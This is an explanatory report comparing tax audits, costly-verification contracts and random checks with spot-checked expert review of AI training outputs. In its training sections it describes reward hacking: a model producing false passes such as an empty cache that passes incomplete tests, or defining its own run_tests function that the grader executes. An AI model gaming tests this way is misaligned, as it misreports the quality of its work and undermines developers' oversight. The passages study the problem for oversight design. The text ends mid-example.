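# Random audits and costly verification as models of spot-checked AI feedback

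## What is a random audit, and what is spot-checked feedback?

In a random audit, one party picks another party's report at random from a larger set and checks it, at some cost. Tax agencies work this way because they don't have enough staff to check every return. Economists have studied such audits since the 1970s as a problem of costly verification, asking how often checks must happen and how large the penalty for a false report must be. Spot-checked feedback is a way of training AI models in which a computer program scores everything the model produces and human experts review a small share of it. The two problems look similar in structure, since in both a cheap signal covers every case and a more reliable but expensive one covers a few.

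### The tax return

Suppose a self-employed decorator in the United States earned $10,000 from private clients last year and owes $2,000 in tax on it. No client told the tax agency about the payments, so the decorator knows something the agency cannot see, which economists call private information. The tax return is a report, meaning a claim about that private information. The agency is the principal, the party who wants something done, and the decorator is the agent, the party who does it and knows things the principal cannot see. *Tax Compliance*, by Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein, treats tax enforcement as a problem related to this principal-agent problem, in which an authority that monitors imperfectly has to design its taxes, audits and punishments together.

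An audit is a costly check that reveals whether a report is true. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), for example, audits tax returns by examining the taxpayer's books and records, by mail or in person. It picks some returns at random and others by computer screening, which compares a return with the norms for similar returns. The IRS derives those norms from audits of a random sample, so random audits also supply the data needed for later targeted audits.

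The audit probability, written *p*, is the chance that a given report gets audited. It is tiny for most taxpayers. According to the IRS's *Compliance presence*, a chapter of its annual Data Book, the agency closed 497,621 audits in fiscal year 2025. It processed 271.4 million returns and other forms that year, so there was less than one audit for every 500 documents, though the two counts don't cover quite the same filings. The IRS audits high earners more often. For tax year 2021, it examined 6.6% of individual returns with incomes of $10 million or more, compared with 0.9% of those between $1 million and $5 million.

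If an audit turns up the missing $10,000, the decorator pays the $2,000 plus a penalty. Under the IRS's *Accuracy-related penalty*, this is 20% of the part of an underpayment that comes from negligence or disregard of the rules, or $400 here. According to the tax preparer Jackson Hewitt, the penalty for fraud can rise to 75%, which would be $1,500 here. A penalty cap is a limit on the loss that a principal can impose on a caught agent. In economic models, the cap often comes from limited liability, the rule that nobody can lose more than a fixed amount, such as what they own.

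An audit scheme is incentive compatible when the agent does at least as well by telling the truth as by telling any lie. Whether the decorator's scheme meets that condition depends on both *p* and the penalty, and the theory of audits begins with how far one can substitute for the other. As an example of misreporting in practice, Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, cite an IRS estimate that individual filers underreported their taxes by $278 billion a year between 2014 and 2016, or 16.7% of what they owed.

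Suppose a tax agency announces an audit rate high enough to make everyone report honestly. The audits then find nothing, and the agency could save money by quietly cancelling them. Taxpayers who foresee this have no reason to be deterred. Commitment is the principal's ability to bind itself in advance to an audit rule, even when checking is no longer worthwhile. Some models of tax enforcement assume the agency can commit, while others let it audit only when an audit is worthwhile at that moment.

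The IRS also uses computers to compare returns with the forms that employers and other third parties file, which is much cheaper than a full audit. It closed 987,460 cases this way in fiscal 2025, about twice its number of audits. This check would miss the decorator's omission because there is no form to compare it with.

### How scores train a language model

A language model is a program that continues a text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, picks one at random using those probabilities, and repeats, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. Reinforcement learning adjusts them to make outputs that score well more likely.

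The scores come from a cheap automatic evaluator that runs on every output. It may be a set of unit tests (short programs that check whether code gives the expected result), a reward model (a separate model trained to predict human ratings) or an AI judge. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which the evaluator returns 1 for an output it accepts and 0 for one it rejects. Training pushes up the average score, which is the share of outputs that the evaluator accepts.

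One popular recipe is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model produces a group of outputs for each prompt, and the group's average score serves as the yardstick. An output's advantage is how much better it scored than its group. Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of scores in the group, a step known as group normalisation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

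Here $r_i$ is the score of output $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a programming problem and only the second passes the tests. The scores are 0, 1, 0, 0, with an average of 0.25, so the pass is 0.75 above average and each fail is 0.25 below. The squared differences (0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times) add up to 0.75. Dividing by three, one less than the group size, gives a variance of 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.5. Dividing each difference by 0.5 gives an advantage of 1.5 for the pass and −0.5 for each fail.

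The same sum for the other possible groups of four gives:

| Passes in the group | Pass, before normalisation | Fail, before normalisation | Pass, after | Fail, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

To a first approximation, the update then moves the parameters in the direction

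$$g = \sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives output $y_i$ to prompt $x$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the change of parameters that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. A positive advantage pushes an output's probability up and a negative one pushes it down, harder the larger the number. Both columns of advantages sum to zero within a group, so GRPO never rewards all four attempts at once. When all four pass, or all four fail, nothing moves. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) filters such groups out of its training altogether.

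Normalisation also removes the scale of the scores. If a pass scores 100 points instead of 1, the first group has scores of 0, 100, 0 and 0, with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 50. The advantages are still 1.5 and −0.5. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the change would have raised them from 0.75 and −0.25 to 75 and −25. Developers use both versions, and anyone who plans to penalise a model with very large negative scores needs to know which one is in use.

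### When a pass is wrong

A false pass is an output that the cheap evaluator accepts and an expert review would reject. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found a clear example while repairing a widely used set of programming tasks for AI systems. One task, from a project named flipt, asked for a new cache layer. A cache keeps results so that a program doesn't have to fetch them again, and it needs one function to store a result and another to look it up. The tests covered only the error cases, so a store function that does nothing and a lookup function that always returns false would together pass all of them. A programmer who read this code would reject it almost at once, because the cache never holds anything.

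Suppose that output is in the four-output group. The other three attempts build a real cache, but each has a small bug that fails a test, so they score 0. The empty cache scores 1. Its advantage is 1.5, the largest in the table, so the update makes empty caches more likely and the three attempts that nearly worked less likely.

Reward hacking happens when training raises the measured reward by producing false passes instead of good work. In one of the two training environments in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model learned to define its own run_tests function, which the grader then executed. A developer can't detect reward hacking from the score alone. If 40% of a model's outputs are correct and 5% are false passes, the tests accept 45%. If training shifts this to 35% correct and 30% false passes, the tests accept 65%. The developer sees a gain of 20 points,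 but the share of working code has fallen by 5 points.

Moya and colleagues proved that, in general, a developer cannot spot this by studying the training records more closely. A correct output and a false pass both receive a 1, so the evaluator's scores, and every update that follows from them, are the same whether all the accepted outputs are sound or many are not. The proof assumes a monitor that has only those records. A reviewer who knows what a cache is brings knowledge that the records lack, and the developer pays for that knowledge in an expert review, the costly and more reliable check by a person or a stronger verifier.

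### Why experts see so few outputs

Dan and colleagues also report how long it takes to gain such knowledge. Twenty-three contracted engineers spent 404 hours judging 200 benchmark tasks that earlier audits had flagged, or about two hours per task. An ordinary model output may well take less time to judge, since each of these tasks had an instruction, a reference solution and hidden tests to compare.

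*AgentFrontier* (2025) puts the cost of automatically verifying one candidate problem at about $0.18, which covers three solution attempts by an AI agent. Nearly all of that pays for the model's text, since the code runs locally at no charge, so running unit tests alone should cost less. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the two-hour review costs $200, roughly a thousand times as much. Because the two jobs differ, only the order of magnitude is reliable.

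That gap grows with the number of outputs used in training. In Li and colleagues' LeetCode experiments, which use short programming puzzles, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 prompts for every update, or 256 answers, and each experiment ran for 40 updates. If an expert needed only ten minutes per answer, reading them all would take about 43 working hours per update and over 1,700 for the whole experiment, which is small by industrial standards.

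Software companies already face the same shortage of human reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026) studied pull requests (proposed code changes, which colleagues normally review before accepting) at one company where AI had sped up coding. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The company kept pace by letting more changes skip human review. Adding AI review may not ease the load on human reviewers, though. In a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no correlation between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up with the volume. This is weak evidence on its own, since the most overloaded teams may be the ones that turn to AI reviewers. *One-Sided Verification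 Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shortage in science, where AI systems can propose solutions to open problems faster than specialists can check them.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) generalize this pattern in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that automating a task gets cheaper as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but verifying the result depends on human time, which does not get cheaper in the same way, so verification becomes the scarce resource. They also warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two can share blind spots. Their model is theoretical and assumes that good checking needs people. The shortage eases where a stronger automatic check exists. Li and colleagues, for example, note that their strong verifier was cheap enough to run on everything, so they limited their audits by choice.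 The argument applies most to work that only a knowledgeable person can judge, such as whether a program does what its user meant.

### An example with a 2% review rate

For example, a developer might train a model to write code, with four outputs per prompt. Tests score each output 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The developer picks 2% of the passing outputs at random for expert review, and the experts' verdicts are always right. Failing outputs get no review because the aim is to catch false passes, which are incorrect outputs that passed the tests. When a review finds a false pass, the developer replaces its score of 1 with a penalty.

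The experts read 20 out of 1,000 passing outputs. If 100 of the 1,000 are false, the experts catch two of those on average, and the other 98 keep their score of 1. A 2% audit rate is within the range that rich American taxpayers face, but far below the 28% to 33% of passing outputs that Li and colleagues budgeted for in their main experiments.

The vocabulary of the tax case carries over, with some strain:

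| Term | Tax return | Training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principal | The tax agency | The developer |
| Agent | The decorator | The model |
| Private information | Cash income | Whether a passing output really works |
| Report | The return | An output that goes forward as good |
| Cheap check on every case | Computer matching of forms | The tests |
| Audit | Examination of the books | Expert review |
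| Audit probability *p* | Under 1% for most people | 2% of passes |
| Penalty | A fine, up to a legal cap | A score below that of a pass |

The analogy is weakest in the second and third rows. The decorator knows about the cash, has probably heard of audits, and weighs the risk before filing. A model in training need not know that its cache is empty, and it receives the penalty only afterwards, as one of the four numbers in its group.

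Raising the audit rate from 2% to 50% would take 25 times as many expert hours, so a developer has good reason to hope that larger penalties can make up for infrequent audits. A tax agency that is free to set its fines can, in principle, rely on this approach.

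## How rare can audits be if the penalty is large enough?

If an agent weighs only average gains and losses, and the principal can charge any fine, audits can be as rare as the principal likes. The economist Gary Becker made this argument about crime in his 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted as Becker, 1974). He treated an offence as an ordinary choice, which a person makes when it promises more than the same time and resources would bring elsewhere.

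### Becker's condition

Suppose an agent can gain *g* by making a false report. With probability *p* the principal audits the report, discovers the lie and charges a fine *F*. The agent keeps *g* in either case, so on average the lie brings

$$(1-p)\,g + p\,(g - F) = g - pF$$

An honest report brings zero, so lying doesn't pay as long as

$$pF \ge g, \quad \text{or} \quad p \ge \frac{g}{F}$$

An agent who cares only about the average payoff is called risk neutral. Such an agent is indifferent when *pF* equals *g*, and Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, assume that an indifferent person obeys. Because only the product *pF* matters, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the audit rate. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the same calculation to language models.

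For the decorator, *g* is the $2,000 of unpaid tax and *F* is $2,400 (the tax plus the 20% penalty), so the IRS would have to audit 83% of such returns. With the 75% fraud penalty, *F* is $3,500 and the IRS would have to audit 57%. If it audits only 1%, *F* would have to be $200,000. Polinsky and Shavell calculated that, with the 1995 audit rate of 1.7% and a 20% penalty, a taxpayer could expect to pay about two cents for every dollar of tax evaded.

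### Why the largest fine is the cheapest

Suppose 1,000 agents can each gain 100 by cheating, and an audit costs the principal 10. Deterring them with a fine of 200 requires an audit probability of *p* = 1/2, which means 500 audits at a cost of 5,000. A fine of 10,000 requires *p* = 1%, which means 10 audits at a cost of 100. In general, with a fine of *F*, the audits cost 1,000 × 10 × 100/*F*, or 1,000,000/*F*.

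| Fine | Audit probability | Audits | Cost of audits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 50% | 500 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 10 |

The expected fine is 100 in every row, so the agents behave the same way in all four schemes. Nobody cheats, so nobody pays a fine, and threatening a fine of 100,000 costs the principal no more than threatening a fine of 200.

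Becker concluded that if offenders are risk neutral, society should push *p* towards zero and raise the fine to match. He set no upper limit on the fine. Polinsky and Shavell limit it to the agent's wealth and prove that the best fine equals that limit. If the fine *F* is below the agent's wealth, the principal can raise it and cut *p* so that *pF* stays the same. Behaviour doesn't change but the principal spends less on audits, so the original fine can't have been the best one. Models of contracts with costly checks similarly limit the penalty to confiscation.

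Most of the saving comes from the first increases in the fine, though. Raising it from 200 to 1,000 saves 4,000, while raising it from 10,000 to 100,000 saves only 90. Even a small drawback of very large fines would outweigh that last saving, and economists have found several drawbacks.

### Agents who can't pay

If each of the 1,000 agents owns 2,000, the fine can't exceed 2,000, so *p* can't go below 5% and the audits cost 500. If each owns only 50, even a certain audit fails, because the most an agent can lose is half the gain. (This assumes that the gain itself is out of reach, for example because the agent has already spent it.)

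Polinsky and Shavell find that the principal should tolerate some cheating when agents' wealth limits the fine. Suppose the agents' gains from cheating are spread evenly between 0 and 200, each act of cheating does 100 of harm to others, and the fine can't exceed 200. An audit probability of 50% makes the expected fine 100, which deters everyone whose gain is less than the harm. Cutting the probability to 45% saves 500 in audits but lowers the expected fine to 90, so 50 more agents cheat, those with gains between 90 and 100. They do 5,000 of harm and gain about 4,750, a net loss of about 250, which is less than the 500 saved.

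This result depends on counting the cheats' gains as a benefit to society. In his 1970 essay *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) asked what evidence there was that society values what a murderer or an arsonist gains. If the gains don't count, the 50 extra cheats cost 5,000, ten times what the principal saved. Polinsky and Shavell accept that leaving gains out would call for more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence.

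Offenders' lack of money also helps explain why societies use prison. Polinsky and Shavell cite a US government survey in which almost half of jail inmates reported incomes below $600 in the month before their arrest. They argue that a state should turn to prison only if the largest possible fine is too weak, since fines are cheaper to impose.

But offenders' limited wealth can't explain why most fines are so small. Polinsky and Shavell note that most parking fines in the US were under $50, and that fines on companies for health and safety violations were often tiny compared with the companies' assets. They argue that governments could double many fines and spend less on enforcement without reducing deterrence.

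### Agents who dislike risk

A risk-averse person prefers a certain loss of 100 to a 1% chance of losing 10,000. Becker thought risk aversion strengthened the case for rare audits, since a small chance of a large penalty deters such people more than a certain loss of the same average size. Polinsky and Shavell agree about the deterrence, but they show that the harm to people from bearing this risk can exceed the savings from auditing less often.

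Suppose each agent owns 10,000 and values money by its square root, a standard model of someone who values each extra unit less than the last. A fine of 200 lowers the square root from 100 to about 98.99, a loss of 1.005, so a 50% chance of that fine is an average loss of 0.5025. A fine of 10,000 takes everything, a loss of 100, so a chance of only 0.5025% deters equally well. The principal needs about 5 audits instead of the 10 that risk-neutral agents require.

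But the average fine per cheat has also fallen, from 100 to about 50. Suppose 200 of the agents are determined enough to cheat under either scheme. The small fine brings in 20,000 from them on average, and the large one about 10,050. By switching to the large fine, the principal saves 4,950 on audits but loses 9,950 in revenue. The cheats are no better off, because the extra risk cancels out what they save in fines. In this example, the small fine is better if there are 100 or more determined cheats, and the large fine is better if there are fewer.

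Polinsky and Shavell find that the largest fine is again the best one, even for risk-averse people, when everyone obeys the rule and the auditors never make a mistake. Nobody then bears the risk of being fined, so the objection no longer applies.

### Honest agents who pay by mistake

Auditors do make mistakes. Suppose that 1% of audits of honest agents wrongly end in a fine. With a fine of 200, an honest agent faces a 50% chance of an audit and a 1% chance that the audit goes wrong, which is a 0.5% chance of losing 200. With a fine of 10,000, the chance is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. The average loss is 1 in both cases, but the standard deviation is very different. For a fine *F* that an agent pays with probability *q*, it is

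$$F\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

| | Fine of 200 | Fine of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that an honest agent pays | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Average loss | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 14 | 100 |
| Wrongful fines per 1,000 honest agents | 5 | 0.1 |

Under the small fine, five honest agents lose 200 each. Under the large one, one honest agent loses everything about once in every ten rounds of audits. Risk-neutral agents would be indifferent between the two, and for them Polinsky and Shavell find that the largest fine is still best, even with mistakes. For risk-averse agents, mistakes can greatly lower the best fine, because honest people usually far outnumber cheats and all of them bear the risk of being fined by mistake.

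Mistakes also weaken deterrence, whatever the agents think of risk. An honest agent already expects to lose 1, so cheating adds only 99 to the expected fine. If auditors also miss 10% of the false reports that they examine, the condition becomes

$$(1 - 0.10 - 0.01)\,pF \ge g$$

The principal then needs to audit with a probability of about 56% with the small fine and 1.12% with the large one. Both probabilities rise by the same proportion, so mistakes of this kind don't favour either scheme.

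This assumes that the chance of punishment doesn't depend on the size of the punishment, but Becker noted that juries may refuse to convict when penalties are very high. In eighteenth-century England, the law allowed the death penalty for many less serious crimes, but courts seldom carried it out. Suppose auditors facing a fine of 10,000 act on only one in five of the false reports they find. The expected fine falls from 100 to 20, and the principal needs 50 audits to bring it back to 100. Polinsky and Shavell add that heavy penalties may lead offenders to put more effort into hiding what they did.

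### Small offences and large ones

Stigler's main objection to very large penalties was that they give offenders no reason to avoid worse offences. If a thief will lose a hand for stealing five dollars, he wrote, the thief might as well take $5,000. Economists call the deterrent effect of a higher penalty for a worse offence marginal deterrence, and there is none if every offence already carries the maximum.

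Suppose an agent can cheat a little and gain 120, or cheat a lot and gain 180. With a fine of 10,000 for either and *p* = 1%, the expected fine is 100. The small cheat is worth 20 after the expected fine and the large one is worth 80, so the agent cheats a lot. If the principal cuts the fine for the small cheat to 3,000, its expected fine falls to 30. The small cheat is now worth 90, so the agent chooses it.

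Under the lower fine, agents who could gain between 30 and 100 from the small cheat will now cheat, though they were honest before. Polinsky and Shavell show that some reduction is still worthwhile when the principal can't fully deter the large offence. The principal could instead raise the audit probability for worse offences, as police do when they work harder to find a kidnapper who has killed the victim.

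Sometimes one audit covers offences of every size, as when a tax auditor checks a whole return. The principal then can't choose a separate *p* for each offence and has to audit often enough to deter the worst ones. If that takes an audit rate of 5%, the expected fine equals the harm when the fine is 200 for an offence that does 10 of harm and 10,000 for one that does 500. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that fines should rise with harm in this case and reach the maximum only for the most harmful offences.

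### What punishment costs everyone else

Becker treated a fine as costing society almost nothing, since the money only changes hands. Prison costs society more, because the prisoner loses freedom and income while others pay for the guards and buildings. He reported that the US was spending about $1 billion a year on prisons, probation and parole in the mid-1960s.

The cost of punishment doesn't by itself justify frequent audits. If a state doubles its sentences and catches half as many offenders, the total number of years served stays the same while the cost of catching people falls. Polinsky and Shavell show that the longest possible sentence is therefore best when offenders are risk neutral about time in prison. The result can change if the first year hurts more than later ones, either because of the stigma of having been in prison or because people care less about the distant future. Doubling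 the sentence then deters less than twice as well, so the state must catch more than half as many people to keep deterrence the same. Total years served go up, and the extra cost may exceed what the state saves on police.

A large penalty can also do harm even if it is never imposed. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records. In the model, a larger penalty does the hospital more harm, whether or not the hospital catches anyone, since employees who fear heavy fines may work less well.

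Adding such a cost to the example with 1,000 agents gives a best fine that is well short of the maximum. If each unit of fine costs the principal 0.1 in lost work, the total cost is

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{F} + 0.1F$$

This is 5,020 for a fine of 200 and 1,100 for a fine of 10,000. It is lowest, at about 630, for a fine of around 3,200, where the audit probability is about 3%.

### Certainty and severity in practice

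For a risk-neutral agent, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the punishment. Becker cited two studies, by Smigel and Ehrlich, of seven serious crimes in US states. Both a higher chance of conviction and a heavier punishment went with fewer offences, but the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. Becker inferred from this that offenders like risk, since people who like risk mind a small chance of a long sentence less than a guaranteed sentence of the same average length.

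The evidence is weaker than it looks. The studies measured the chance of conviction by dividing convictions by recorded offences. If a state's police record only half of its burglaries, the state will appear to have fewer burglaries and a higher conviction rate, even if nobody there has been deterred. Becker warned that such ratios contained large errors. Offenders who care little about the later years of a long sentence would also produce the same pattern, even if they did not enjoy risk.

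The condition also depends on the audit rate people believe they face, which may differ from the true rate. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of people who treat any chance below 1% as if it were 1%. Raising the true rate from 0.5% to 1% would then waste money. By the same reasoning, a principal could cut audits from 1% to 0.5% without losing any deterrence, as long as the belief lasted.

Field experiments give better evidence on certainty because researchers can randomly choose who faces an audit. Benjamin Olken's 2007 study covered more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. He measured missing spending by comparing each road's official cost with an independent engineers' estimate. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut missing spending by eight percentage points. Some money still went missing when an audit was certain, so under Becker's condition the penalty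 some officials expected after an audit must have been too small to deter them.

The Danish experiment that Henrik Kleven and colleagues reported in 2011 covered more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax agency thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to a random selection from both groups. Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more of the income that only they could report. Neither affected income that employers or banks had already reported to the agency, where there was almost no evasion to begin with.

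Both experiments found that more certain audits improve honesty, but neither varied the size of the fines, so they don't show how much larger a fine would have to be to replace those audits. The Danish results help explain why most people pay their taxes even though audits are rare and penalties are modest. When an employer has reported a salary, computer matching makes the chance of detecting underreporting close to 100% without an audit.

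## Which reports should be checked, and should the checking be random?

Becker's condition uses the same audit probability for everyone. But a principal usually sees each report before deciding whether to audit it, and some reports are more tempting to fake than others. For example, few people overstate their income to the tax agency. A principal can save money by checking only the reports that a liar would want to make. Economists first worked out which reports those are by studying loans and insurance.

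Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked why firms with only a few owners often issue bonds that promise a fixed sum, when repayments that rise and fall with profits would let the firm and its lender share the risk. Insurance policies raise a similar question, because their deductibles leave small losses uncovered. Townsend's explanation was that one party knows what happened and the other has to pay to find out.

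### Why a loan promises a fixed sum

Suppose a borrower needs 3 to start a project. The project will earn between 0 and 10, with every amount equally likely, so it earns 5 on average. Only the borrower sees the result, but the lender can pay 1 for a check that reveals it exactly. The two agree in advance which reports the lender will check and what the borrower will pay after each report. For now, the lender either always checks a given report or never does.

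Suppose the lender never checks reports of 7 or 8, and the contract asks for 4 after a report of 7 and 5 after a report of 8. A borrower who earned 8 would report 7 and keep the difference, so nobody would ever pay 5. Borrowers will always pick the smallest payment that comes without a check. The reports that the lender doesn't check must therefore all carry the same payment, *D*. (Townsend showed that ignoring contracts that invite lies costs nothing, since the parties can always rewrite such a contract to ask openly for what the borrower was going to do anyway.)

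The lender can't collect more than *D* from anyone, because a borrower who earned more can always pay *D* and avoid a check. The lender also has to check every report from a borrower who earned less than *D*, since that borrower can't pay it.

The lender can therefore collect at most *D* or the borrower's whole income, whichever is smaller. The lender collects exactly that by checking only the borrowers who earned less than *D* and taking everything they earned. Any other contract with the same *D* collects no more and needs at least as many checks. If it collects less, the lender has to raise *D* to make up the difference, which means checking more often.

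This is an ordinary loan, in which the borrower either pays the promised sum or goes bankrupt, is investigated and loses everything. Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, proved that this standard debt contract is the best one in a simple model of this kind of lending.

To find *D*, add up what the lender expects. The borrower earns at least *D* with probability 1 − *D*/10 and pays *D*. Otherwise the borrower hands over *D*/2 on average, and the lender spends 1 on a check. The lender breaks even when

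$$D\left(1-\frac{D}{10}\right) + \frac{D}{10}\cdot\frac{D}{2} - \frac{D}{10} = 0.9D - \frac{D^2}{20} = 3$$

which gives *D* ≈ 4.42. The lender checks 44% of the time and spends 0.44 on checks on average. The borrower keeps what is left of the average income of 5 after the loan and the checks, which is 1.56.

The cost of a check matters a great deal:

| Cost of a check | Promised payment | Chance of a check | Borrower keeps, on average |
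| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.68 | 37% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 4.42 | 44% | 1.56 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 60% | 0.80 |

When a check costs 2, the borrower ends up 1.20 worse off than if checks were free, though the lender checks only 60% of the time. The lender has to recover the cost by raising the promised payment, but then more borrowers fail to make it and the lender has to check more often. If a check costs more than about 2.25, no promised payment is high enough for the lender to break even.

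Some worthwhile projects also go without a loan. If each check costs 1, the most the lender can collect on average, after paying for checks, is 4.05, when *D* is 9. A project that needs 4.5 and earns 5 on average therefore can't get funding, although it would pay for itself if everyone could see the result. Gale and Hellwig found that investment never exceeds the level that would be best if information were free, and falls short of it whenever costly bankruptcy is possible.

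Instead of a fixed sum, the lender could take a share of the profits, as a shareholder does, but would then have to check every report, because any understatement, however small, would save the borrower money. To recover 3 for the loan and 1 for the check, the lender would need 80% of the income, and the borrower would keep only 1 on average.

Being lenient with bankrupt borrowers is also expensive. If the lender took three-quarters of a bankrupt borrower's income instead of all of it, the promised payment would have to rise to 5.24. The lender would check 52% of the time, and the borrower would keep 1.48 on average, less than under the harsher contract.

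### When the borrower dislikes risk

That last comparison assumes that the borrower cares only about averages. Townsend studied a risk-averse borrower and found that the lender should still check only the low reports, but should use the checks to provide insurance. He showed that if the lender is risk neutral and every check costs the same, every borrower the lender checks should end up with the same amount.

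For example, the borrower could promise to pay 6. If the project earns less than that, the lender checks and leaves the borrower with exactly 1, even if this means paying the borrower something. This happens in 60% of cases, where the project earns 3 on average, of which 1 goes to the borrower, 1 pays for the check and 1 is left for the lender. In the other 40% the lender receives 6, so it still breaks even, with an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3. The borrower keeps 1.40 on average instead of 1.56 but is much less likely to be left with almost nothing.

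Townsend explained deductibles with the same mathematics. The fixed payment becomes the premium, and asking for a check becomes filing a claim. A policyholder will file only if the payout exceeds the cost of proving the loss, so small losses go uninsured. He also considered the case where the cost of proving a loss is a fixed fraction of the payout. If the fraction is zero, the best policy covers everything, and as the fraction approaches one, the best policy approaches no insurance.

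In each of these contracts, the principal checks the reports that lead to better treatment, such as a smaller repayment or an insurance payout. The developer in the 2% example does the same by reviewing only outputs that pass the tests, since a pass is the result a model would benefit from faking.

### Why a coin toss is cheaper

Townsend assumed for his results that the lender either always or never checks a given report, but he also showed that checking at random can be better for both parties.

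Suppose incomes can only be 10 or 2. A high earner owes 6 and keeps 4, and a low earner owes 2 and keeps nothing. A high earner who claims to be a low earner pays 2 and keeps 8. If the principal checks the claim, the liar keeps nothing.

When the principal checks every claim of low income, a liar ends up with 0 and an honest high earner with 4. This is more deterrence than the principal needs. If the principal checks with probability *p* instead, a risk-neutral high earner tells the truth as long as

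$$4 \ge 8(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p \ge \frac{1}{2}$$

The principal can toss a coin for each low report and halve the cost of checking without tempting anyone to lie.

If the principal can also impose an extra penalty *F* on a caught liar, on top of taking the whole income, the condition becomes

$$4 \ge 8(1-p) - pF, \quad \text{or} \quad p \ge \frac{4}{8+F}$$

With *F* = 8, *p* falls to 25%. With *F* = 32 it falls to 10%, and with *F* = 392 to 1%. As in Becker, a harsher penalty makes up for a lower chance of being caught, but here this applies only to the reports that are worth faking.

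The required *p* also depends on how much more high earners owe than low earners. If a high earner owes *T* instead of 6, and there is no extra penalty, *p* must be at least (*T* − 2)/8. The principal needs to check one low report in eight if high earners owe 3, and every low report if they owe all 10. If both groups owe 2, nobody has a reason to lie and no checks are necessary.

Townsend added that some agents fear ruin so much that almost no checking is necessary. Suppose the agents value money by its logarithm, which falls without limit as the amount approaches zero. If a caught liar keeps 0.01, *p* can be as low as 10%, and if a caught liar keeps one millionth, 4.4%. By leaving a caught liar with less, the principal can make *p* as small as it likes, but not zero, because the threat requires some chance of a check.

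Townsend noted that random checks were already common when he was writing. The timing of government bank audits was partly random, and companies checked their own divisions at random.

### Sharing profits with random checks

Random checks also make profit sharing affordable. Go back to the loan of 3, and let the lender take a share *s* of whatever the borrower reports. A borrower who earned *y* and reports a smaller amount *m* keeps *y* − *sm* if the lender doesn't check, and nothing if the lender does. Honesty pays as long as

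$$(1-s)\,y \ge (1-p)(y - sm)$$

The borrower who earned the full 10 is the most tempted, so the lender has to check a report of *m* with probability

$$p(m) = \frac{s(10-m)}{10-sm}$$

The lender breaks even with a share of about 69.6%. It then has a 70% chance of checking a report of 0, a 53% chance of checking a report of 5 and a 19% chance of checking a report of 9. It never needs to check a report of 10, since nobody with a lower income gains by making it. Averaged over all incomes, the chance of a check is 48%, compared with 100% when the lender checks everything.

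The next table compares this contract with the earlier ones. The last column gives the guaranteed amount that a risk-averse borrower, who values money by its square root, would find just as good as each contract.

| Contract | Chance of a check | Borrower keeps, on average | Worth to a risk-averse borrower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debt, lender takes everything in bankruptcy | 44% | 1.56 | 0.77 |
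| Debt, bankrupt borrower keeps 1 | 60% | 1.40 | 1.28 |
| 80% share, lender checks every report | 100% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 69.6% share, random checks | 48% | 1.52 | 1.35 |

For a risk-neutral borrower, plain debt is still slightly better than this sharing contract. For the risk-averse borrower, sharing with random checks is the best of the four. Its advantage is a little larger than the table shows, because a borrower who fears losing everything would stay honest with fewer checks.

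But a lender can't just keep the debt contract and investigate fewer bankruptcies. A borrower who earned 4.50 and owes 4.42 keeps only 0.08 by being honest, but could claim to have earned nothing and keep the whole 4.50 unless the lender checks. The lender would have to check such claims 98% of the time to deter the lie. To benefit from random checks, the lender also has to change the payments, so that honest borrowers keep enough to make lying not worth the risk.

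### Brigands and villages

Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, worked out what the payments and checks should be when there are many levels of wealth. The title comes from an Akira Kurosawa film in which brigands demand tribute from a village without knowing how rich it is. They can find out by plundering the village, but this is costly, especially if samurai defend it. A tax agency faces the same problem with taxpayers, and a manager faces it with subordinates who may hide some of their profits.

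In one of their examples, half of the villages have a wealth of 1, a quarter have 2 and a quarter have 3. A check costs 1, and a village caught lying loses everything. The brigands do best with this scheme:

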